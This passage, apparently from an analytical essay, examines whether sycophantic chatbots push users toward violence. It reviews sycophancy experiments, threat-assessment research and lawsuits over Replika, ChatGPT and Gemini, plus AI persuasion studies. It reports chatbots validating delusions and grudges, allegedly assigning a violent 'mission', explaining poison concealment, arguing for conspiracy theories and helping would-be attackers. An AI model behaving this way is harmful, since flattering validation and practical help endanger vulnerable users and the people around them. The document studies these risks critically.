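Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They randomly assigned each participant to receive replies that either endorsed or criticised the participant's behaviour in a conflict. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares the two groups.

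| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| A real conflict from the participant's past, in an eight-turn live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

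The live chat was the closest to ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest, though still clear. Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly changed these ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those given criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given endorsement. Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice, which matters because the loop depends on users returning.

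The experiments had no neutral condition, so the critical replies may have caused some of the gap by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues did look at neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement.

The confidence interval for the live chat implies that participants' sense of being right differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, more than ten times the shift assumed in the bell-curve example. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because feeling right about a quarrel is very different from being willing to hurt someone. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the exchange, so the effect may have faded within days.

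The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This suggests that an agreeable chatbot may feed hostility just by leaving out the other side, whereas Beck's programmes told viewers that the Tides Foundation was dangerous.

### Whose message does the chatbot amplify?

A critic could object that a chatbot that agrees with a user only returns the user's own message, which would make the user both originator and receiver. Allen compares such a chatbot to the mirror in which the violent hero of *Taxi Driver* rehearses his threats, except that the chatbot answers.

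The critic is mostly right about the content. Even in the simulation, where the chatbot can make up evidence, it only supports whatever the user said last and never aims to convince anyone.

But hearing her own opinion repeated would not change an ideal Bayesian's mind, because it would give her no new evidence. The simulated user changes her mind because she treats the reply as a report from somebody else. Real users seem to make the same mistake, in effect counting their own opinion twice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and endorsement had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective.

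The chatbot adds certainty, and sometimes new reasons. The simulated user starts with no view, so her first opinion is as random as a coin toss, yet she may end up 99 per cent sure of it. It would be odd to say this conviction originated with her, since she didn't have it until the chatbot answered her. In the experiments, too, people arrived with the same kinds of conflict but left with different views of them, and only the replies could explain the difference.

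As the objection brings out, a sycophantic chatbot also amplifies good impulses, which the original model does not include. A user who thinks he ought to apologise will hear that he should. When the simulated chatbot was always sycophantic, about half of the users became sure of the truth and about half became sure of the falsehood, so the average belief stayed at 50 per cent. A survey of average opinion would have shown no effect, but the wider spread of beliefs could still matter for rare acts.

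Real chatbots agree with some statements more readily than others. ChatGPT and Claude never actively encouraged the institute's simulated extremists, so a chatbot will probably resist a user who announces a plan for revenge. It is much more likely to agree with a user who only complains about his former employer, and he may go through the loop many times before he mentions violence.

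## Which users might act, and what the known cases show

Unlike a broadcaster, which never meets most of its audience, a chatbot's developer can look back at what its users typed. But research in threat assessment, in which psychologists and police try to judge whether a particular person is moving towards an attack, suggests that it would still be hard to pick out the dangerous users before they act.

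### What separates attackers from people who never attack

J. Reid Meloy, who helped to describe the "personal tipping point", also developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. It is a list of 18 signs that someone may become a lone terrorist. Ten are long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a mental disorder. The other eight are warning behaviours, which tend to appear closer to an attack. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, define them roughly as follows:

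- **Pathway:** researching, planning or preparing an attack.
- **Fixation:** an intense preoccupation with a person or cause.
- **Identification:** seeing oneself as a kind of warrior, or identifying with soldiers, police or earlier attackers.
- **Novel aggression:** a first violent act, separate from the plan, that tests whether the person is capable of violence.
- **Energy burst:** more frequent or more varied activity related to the target.
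- **Leakage:** telling a third party about the intention to be violent.
- **Last resort:** growing desperation that leaves no alternative to violence.
- **Direct threat:** threatening the target.

In 2019 Meloy and colleagues compared terrorist attackers with people who had worried the security services but had not attacked anyone. Pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort were more common among the attackers, while direct threats were less common. Fixation was common but did not distinguish the two groups. A related analysis found it in at least two-thirds of a sample of attackers and non-attackers.

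Fixation also tends to come early. Justice Trends' *Dr. Reid Meloy* describes a study of 125 lone-actor terrorists, who typically became preoccupied with a cause before they saw themselves as soldiers for it. Many people presumably never go beyond preoccupation. Someone can be obsessed with a former employer for years, for example, without harming anyone.

Studies differ on which warning behaviours best predict violence. Fixation distinguished school shooters from other students of concern. Almond and colleagues recruited 257 people online who admitted having threatened someone with violence, then compared those who had gone on to be violent with those who had not. Pathway, energy burst and novel aggression were each associated with about three times the odds of violence. Identification and last resort were not among the strongest predictors, and people who never became violent also showed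 a fair number of the behaviours. The data were self-reports by paid survey-takers, whose violence may not have resembled terrorism. Planning is the most consistent warning sign across the studies.

### Why conversations are weak evidence

Fixation is probably the easiest warning behaviour to see in a chat log, but also one of the least useful. A man who believes his former employer has turned the town against him would show it within a few evenings. His planning would be visible only if he asked the chatbot for help. He might buy a weapon, follow his target home or start a fight in a bar without mentioning it to the chatbot.

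Leakage also works differently with a chatbot. A friend who hears about a planned attack can call the police, but a user who tells a chatbot may have told nobody else, and a human sees the message only if the developer's systems flag it. Even a flag may not prevent an attack, since OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's account months before the shooting.

The larger problem is that targeted violence is so rare. Allely and Wicks (2022), who reviewed studies of TRAP-18, think this probably makes it impossible to predict an individual's risk accurately. In the earlier invented example, a billion users commit 1,000 serious attacks a year. A program that flagged 90 per cent of the future attackers and only one in 1,000 of everyone else would be very good, but it would still flag about a million harmless people along with 900 attackers.

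Adding more warning signs raises a user's estimated risk, but it stays low. A susceptible user in that example had a yearly risk of one in 20,000. If pathway, energy burst and novel aggression each tripled the odds, a user with all three would have a risk of about one in 740. This is only an illustration, because Almond and colleagues studied people who had already made threats. TRAP-18 also has no norms, and its publisher, MHS, advises assessors not to count the indicators to get a level of risk.

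Allely and Wicks still think prevention is possible if assessors focus on behaviour and manage the people who worry them. A police unit with a few dozen cases can realistically do that, but a developer with a million flagged accounts would need a response that takes less work per account, such as changing how the chatbot replies to all of them.

### Sorting the allegations

The known cases involve three kinds of output: explicit instructions, practical help with a plan, and non-directive confirmation of a belief or grievance. Only the last fits the stochastic terrorism model in its narrower sense.

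| Case | Main allegation about the chatbot | Legal record |
|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika, 2021 | Non-directive confirmation of a plan he had announced | Pleaded guilty; nine-year sentence in 2023 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT, 2025 | Non-directive confirmation | Died by suicide; victim's estate sued in December 2025 |
| Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini, 2025 | Explicit instruction | Died by suicide; his father sued in March 2026 |
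| Cheryl Gates and ChatGPT, 2025 | Practical help, after non-directive confirmation | Prosecutors dropped the main charges in April 2026; her husband sued in November 2026 |

Only Chail's case led to a conviction. Most of what the public knows about the other three comes from lawsuits, in which one side chooses what to quote.

### Confirmation without an instruction

On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indian civilians. He also thought of himself as a *Star Wars* character, a "murderous Sikh Sith assassin" (Allen, 2025, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*). According to The New Republic, Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app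 Replika, and believed they would be reunited in heaven.

Prosecutors read some of the messages in court. When Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". These replies endorsed what TRAP-18 would class as identification and planning, which are more worrying than fixation.

The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. This finding concerns his illness rather than Replika, but it makes it harder to attribute the plot simply to a shared fantasy. Because Chail pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai's encouragement.

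None of the reported messages ordered Chail to attack, so they count as non-directive. But the case fits the stochastic model poorly, because the model concerns harm that nobody can foresee in any one listener, and Chail had named both his target and his intention. A system that checked for stated assassination plans could have identified him from a single conversation.

Stein-Erik Soelberg's case is a much closer fit. Police said the 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025, according to WTOP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her.

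Unusually, the public can check part of this, because Soelberg posted hours of videos of his chats on YouTube. The Associated Press reported that in the videos ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him. ChatGPT also supported his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him. The public chats contain no discussion of killing her.

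Canadian Lawyer's *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft* reports that OpenAI said it would review the filings and that it was working with mental health clinicians on ChatGPT's responses in "sensitive moments".

If the unpublished chats resemble the public ones, Soelberg's case fits the stochastic model in nearly every way, except that the messages were private. ChatGPT neither told him to attack anyone nor helped him plan an attack, but it made his mother, who lived with him, look like a mortal enemy. Someone reading any single reply might have worried about Soelberg's health without guessing that she was in danger.

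But the case is weaker evidence that ChatGPT's messages caused the killing. The *Wall Street Journal* found police reports of Soelberg's drinking and suicide attempts going back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. As with Byron Williams and the Tides Foundation, there is better evidence that the messages affected whom he feared than that they made him willing to kill.

Other alleged cases of this kind may be less deadly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit over a man who stalked a woman. If non-directive output raises the rate of harmful acts, it should lead to stalking and threats much more often than to murder.

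### The assignment that Gemini allegedly gave

Jonathan Gavalas, the Florida man whose family is suing Google, began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as planning travel. He then switched to its voice mode. According to the lawsuit, Gemini told him that it was sentient and in love with him, and that federal agents were watching him.

The suit alleges that on September 29, Gemini gave Gavalas an "assignment" to go to Miami International Airport, destroy a truck carrying a humanoid robot, and leave no records or witnesses. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he went to the area in tactical gear, armed with knives. The truck never appeared. He killed himself a few days later.

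According to the Miami Herald, Google replied that the exchanges were fantasy role-playing, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google also said that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026.

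Google's account and the family's could both be largely true, because a role-play may begin with both sides treating it as fiction and continue after one of them has stopped doing so. An order given in an agreed game is no more an instruction to the player than a villain's order in a novel is to the reader. But Gavalas drove to a real airport with real knives. The full transcript could show whether Gemini's reminders were clear and well timed, but a count of hotline referrals could not.

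If the alleged words are accurate and Gavalas took them literally, they were an explicit instruction, which puts the case outside the stochastic model, even though it is probably the most alarming of the four. Soelberg's suspicions about his mother were his own, but Gemini allegedly introduced the ideas of the robot, the truck and the mission, which would make it more like an originator than an amplifier. Gavalas probably would not have gone to meet the truck if Gemini had not told him about it.

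A fault that led an AI model to give such an assignment once in many millions of conversations would also be unpredictable and raise the rate of violence, but an investigator could find the cause by reading one transcript. The stochastic terrorism model is about harm that an investigator could not detect even by reading every transcript, because each reply looks tolerable.

### Help with a plan

James Gates sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 5, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT first acted as "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her fears that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. It later allegedly explained how much of a poisonous plant could be fatal and how someone might hide it.

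The first stage is non-directive confirmation and the second is practical help. If the allegations are true, the same chatbot provided both, so the case can't show whether the confirmation alone would have led to anything.

It isn't clear that Gates was poisoned. He became violently ill in July 2025 and in September found a handwritten list of substances, some marked "lethal", with a reminder to clear the chats. Police arrested his wife in October on charges including attempted murder, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025). Prosecutors dropped the attempted murder and food contamination charges for insufficient evidence. WCJM 100.9 The Bull's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) adds that prosecutors could not prove an "overt act" and that she faces no pending charges. OpenAI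 said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

The alleged chats also show why a transcript is hard to interpret. In them, Cheryl Gates presented her questions as self-protection, saying that her husband might poison her. A woman who really feared her husband could have written the same messages. When she asked whether the poison would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason", though it had no way of knowing her reason.

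The most common allegation in attacks on strangers is that AI gave practical help. Allen cites five cases in which extremists had used AI while planning: a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, a school stabbing in Finland and the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on when and where he would find the most victims. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm (Fortune, 2026).

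OpenAI fairly distinguishes between informing someone and persuading them, but its reply would not excuse everything, because a chatbot can save an attacker time by collecting scattered facts. Allen makes a similar distinction. As of December 2025, he regarded Chail's as the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped radicalise someone towards political violence, though he noted that a French case then before the courts might be another.

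In tests published in 2026 by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as users interested in school shootings, assassinations and bombings and asked ten popular chatbots for practical information. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of responses.

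These results are bad, but they aren't evidence of persuasion. The characters the researchers played had shown an interest in violence before they asked for anything, and the researchers recorded whether a chatbot answered, not whether it made anyone keener on violence. The closest thing to persuasion was on Character.AI, where chatbots actively encouraged violence in seven cases. One gave an explicit instruction, suggesting that the user "use a gun" on a health insurance executive.

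In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, ChatGPT and DeepSeek uncritically validated simulated extremists in at most 7 per cent of replies, yet both were among the eight chatbots that usually helped the would-be attackers in CNN's tests. The two projects used different prompts and scoring, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model can apparently avoid endorsing a user's hatred and then answer his question about rifles, so a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other.

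### How many vulnerable users there are

Lawsuits don't show how often chatbots talk to people in trouble. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT, which then had about 800 million weekly users. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That works out at roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

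OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the signs, then used automated systems to look for them. Because these events are so rare, a small detection error can greatly change the total. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false cases a week, equal to most of OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The detector could also miss people who were unwell but whose messages showed no sign of it. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change as its methods improved.

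The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. A service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell, even if it made none of them so. The World Health Organization has estimated that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, while 0.07 per cent is about one in 1,400.

OpenAI's post included no estimate of how many users were thinking about hurting someone else, which is the most relevant figure for the stochastic terrorism model. Psychosis is a poor substitute, because most people who experience it are never violent, and many violent people have no psychotic illness.

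A study of Claude comes closer to measuring what the chatbot itself contributes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as an AI leaving people with less accurate beliefs, less authentic values, or actions that don't reflect their own values. Other copies of Claude classified the conversations so that no employee had to read them.

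About one conversation in 1,300, or roughly 1,150 in the sample, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Mild cases were far more common. Severe potential to distort the user's moral judgements appeared in about one in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential to distort the user's actions in about one in 6,000. The user seemed seriously vulnerable in about one in 300.

The patterns behind these numbers are close to non-directive confirmation. They included emphatic agreement with stories of persecution and firm judgments about the character of people who weren't in the conversation. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, which fits the experiments on sycophancy. The rate also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, but more people may have begun to confide in Claude.

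Sharma and colleagues counted Claude conversations, while OpenAI counted people, so their figures can't be compared directly. Someone who has 50 conversations a week could be counted up to 50 times under Anthropic's method but only once under OpenAI's. The Claude study also measured only potential harm, since in most cases the researchers could not see what the user later believed or did. They did not link any conversation to an attack.

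### Why a list of cases cannot show a higher rate

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the Gates case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. James Gates is alive, so the count is a bit careless. But even ten actual homicides would be little evidence of how often such cases occur.

The world's homicide rate is more than five per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users killed at a rate of only one per 100,000, they would still commit 8,000 homicides a year. If one in 100 of those killers had complained to ChatGPT about the victim beforehand, reporters could find 80 such cases every year without ChatGPT having caused any of them. The ten known cases are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a large one, because most cases may never come to light.

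The lawsuits include no comparison group. They don't show how many people with similar grievances received similar replies and hurt nobody, or how many attacked someone without having used a chatbot.

The known cases are also a highly selected sample. A case becomes public only if a family finds the chats, a lawyer thinks they justify a lawsuit, and a journalist thinks the lawsuit is worth reporting. The same lawyer, Jay Edelson, represents both Gavalas's father and the estate of Soelberg's mother. There is nothing improper about that, but cases in which a chatbot calmed an angry person down don't lead to lawsuits.

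The number of known cases could also rise without chatbots becoming more dangerous. More people use chatbots each year, and police who have read about earlier cases are more likely to check a suspect's chat history, so some of any rise in lawsuits would come from more checking.

Finally, people in crisis may seek out chatbots. Edelson told the Associated Press that Gavalas was going through a divorce and went to Gemini for comfort. Cheryl Gates allegedly turned to ChatGPT as her marriage broke down. Such a crisis could lead to both long conversations and violence, even if the conversations didn't contribute to the violence. It could also make someone unusually easy to influence.

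## What experiments show about persuasion by AI

Unlike a lawsuit, an experiment can separate a chatbot's influence from the traits of the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a persuasive chatbot and others to have a neutral conversation or none, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Most experiments concern political opinions or conspiracy theories. They test whether a conversation changes what people believe, and some also test whether the change lasts or affects what people do.

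### Changing political opinions

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

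Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much different changes to the model added to its persuasiveness.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training it with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling it to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to pick its most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
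| Using a reward model to pick its most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Replacing GPT-4o from August 2024 with the version from March 2025 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in the later training OpenAI gave them. An update can therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive, whether or not the developer intends it.

The estimated effect of personalisation is surprisingly small. Some models received the participant's opening opinion and reasons, and others also used details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) similarly found that arguments tailored to people's values did no better than arguments tailored only to the information behind their beliefs. Their participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election.

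But these figures measure what extra tailoring adds to a conversation that is already tailored. In the British study, even a model with no profile of the participant could read and answer everything the participant typed. Comparing conversation with a fixed 200-word message gives a better measure of its value. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Some of that advantage may arise because the conversations contained more text.

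The strongest predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make things up increased its errors but did not make it more persuasive.

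*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence that volume matters. The study compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had cash incentives and time to prepare. The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how often the persuader's claims were false.

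This mechanism may work less well for private grievances, because a model can produce dozens of claims about immigration but has only the user's account of a former employer. The results therefore probably apply better to hostility towards a well-known group than to a grudge against one person.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

The beliefs behind some attacks are closer to conspiracy theories than to most policy opinions. The Buffalo gunman, for example, drew on the Great Replacement theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in one and asked them to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes arguing against the reasons given by each person in the treatment group, while a control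 group talked to it about an unrelated subject.

In the first of two experiments, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to them.

These are the figures as first published. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. Costello and colleagues had found that they applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still report a reduction of about 20 per cent. Later experiments also found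 that debunking works, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty dataset.

Evidence again seems to be what makes the conversations persuasive. *Just the facts* tested several changes to the debunking conversation and found that the effect disappeared only when the model was told to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that debunking works even when people think they are talking to a human.

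The same ability can make beliefs less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it, with these average changes in belief:

| Model and instructions | Arguing against | Arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
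| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but earlier studies with the same method found almost no change in such groups. On average, then, GPT-4o could promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it could debunk one. Participants found GPT-4o more collaborative when it argued for the theory, perhaps because it was supporting something they already half believed.

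Telling the model to be accurate reduced the harm by about two-thirds without noticeably weakening its debunking. Some of the reduction came from the model refusing to argue for the theory, or starting to argue against it as it set out the facts. The model could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled users with selected truths.

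OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it. The other companies' models mostly followed the same instruction, so whether a persuasive model raises or lowers risk depends partly on its developer's choices.

For rare acts, very large changes in belief matter more than the average change, and debunking seemed to produce more of them. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. But the average participant started at 55, which left more room to move down than up, and a 40-point rise would have taken them almost to the top of the scale.

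### How long the change lasts

The effects of persuasion on political opinions fade over time. A month after the large British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the study with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

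The effects of debunking faded much less. Costello and colleagues found no significant loss after ten days or two months, and the corrected version of their paper still reports an effect at two months. Perhaps people who have seen why a piece of evidence is weak don't easily go back to trusting it, while a new opinion on housing competes with everything else they hear. The studies differed in too many other ways to test that explanation.

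To assess the risk of violence, it would be more useful to know how long a belief lasts after a chatbot has promoted it. Costello and colleagues could not measure this because they told participants straight afterwards that the model had misled them, and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, this left belief almost six points lower than at the start. This is encouraging, but users of an agreeable chatbot don't normally get such a correction.

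Fading also matters less if the user comes back every evening and each conversation restores what had faded since the last. But later conversations might add very little, because the user has already heard the arguments. An experiment with a single conversation can't show which of these happens. Even a brief change could matter if it came when the user had a weapon and a target.

### Signing petitions and giving money

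Two recent studies measured real actions as well as opinions. In the first, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 tried to get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Signing meant submitting a name and email address to the petition's website. After conversations of about seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the other, than people who had discussed a neutral subject.

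The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could still exist, but the pattern was similar in the second experiment. Instructions to give facts about the issue changed opinions most and raised signing least, though still by 16.2 points.

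The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. This may be the most worrying result for anyone applying the stochastic terrorism model to chatbots. A user with a grievance already supports his own cause, so a chatbot might make him more likely to act without changing his beliefs, an effect that a study measuring only beliefs would miss.

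However, every persuasive AI model in these experiments had instructions to get people to sign a petition. The experiments therefore tested something closer to a harmless explicit instruction than to non-directive output. A better test of the stochastic terrorism model would use an AI that made people angry about the treatment of pigs without mentioning a petition, and then measure whether they looked for one.

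In the second study of actions, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers. The 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

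These actions are easy, legal and respectable. Someone willing to sign a petition may need only a reminder, but an attacker has to overcome fear of prison and, usually, a strong reluctance to hurt people. So a 20-point increase in signatures gives no useful estimate of the increase in attacks.

People also hesitate to act in public on a belief that might embarrass them. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their chosen theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Beliefs had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so concern for reputation may be keeping people from posting. Someone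 who has already fallen out with everyone he knows might worry less about his reputation.

### From these experiments to violence

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, asked directly about support for political violence. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 1,042 who suspected one behind the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each shooting, a language model argued against these suspicions. Participants' belief in a conspiracy fell about 7 points more than it did in a group that discussed something else.

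In the Kirk experiment, debunking did not change support for political violence, which averaged 12.1 after debunking and 12.0 after the unrelated conversation. Support was already near the bottom of the scale, so it had little room to fall. A follow-up about a month later found slightly lower belief in conspiracy theories generally, but no significant effect on beliefs about a more recent attack on a church.

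The result is weak evidence against a harmful effect, because the model was used to correct people rather than inflame them. The experiment also had only about 350 people in each of three groups, far too few to detect the shift in the earlier bell-curve example, and attacks themselves are too rare for an experiment like this to count.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) tests persuasion on simulated people. One copy of a small Llama model tries to influence another copy, which plays a person with attitudes and demographic details taken from an American survey. This is a safe way to test extreme conversations, but a real person might respond very differently from a model playing one.

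People who volunteer for experiments may also be unlike people who carry out attacks. Participants are usually paid and know that they are in a study. Someone as ill as Stein-Erik Soelberg might never sign up, or might fail the attention checks. The evidence on people with extreme views is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues found that the firmest election deniers changed the most. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, reports signs that people with more extreme views became entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. Those signs are a reason to be cautious about using debunking chatbots on the people who seem most dangerous.

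AI doesn't always do better than simpler methods. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own political views, with a chatbot or in an essay. The chatbot was not consistently better than the essay at improving attitudes towards the other side.

Unlike the models in nearly all of these experiments, an ordinary assistant has no position to argue for. It may try less hard to persuade and make fewer claims, which suggests a smaller effect. But its apparent neutrality could make it more persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when people thought it was politically biased. By that logic, Gab's Arya might have trouble converting anyone who doesn't already share its politics, while users might trust the same hostile claim if it came from a general-purpose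 assistant.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested models with a general moral outlook, which is closer to a shared disposition. One model judged actions by rules rather than by their consequences, and participants who talked to it became more inclined to do the same. Their average score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 at a later measurement. So a model's general outlook can influence people too, although the researchers chose this one deliberately.

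An ordinary assistant usually follows the user's lead. The conspiracy experiments make it quite plausible that an assistant could strengthen a user's belief that his neighbours are plotting against him, without telling him to do anything. The experiments don't show how often this happens in everyday use, or how many of the people affected would go on to hurt someone. The debunking results suggest that an assistant that questioned the evidence for the plot might weaken the belief instead, so assistants could increase or reduce violence overall.

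## What changes when messages are tailored and not broadcast

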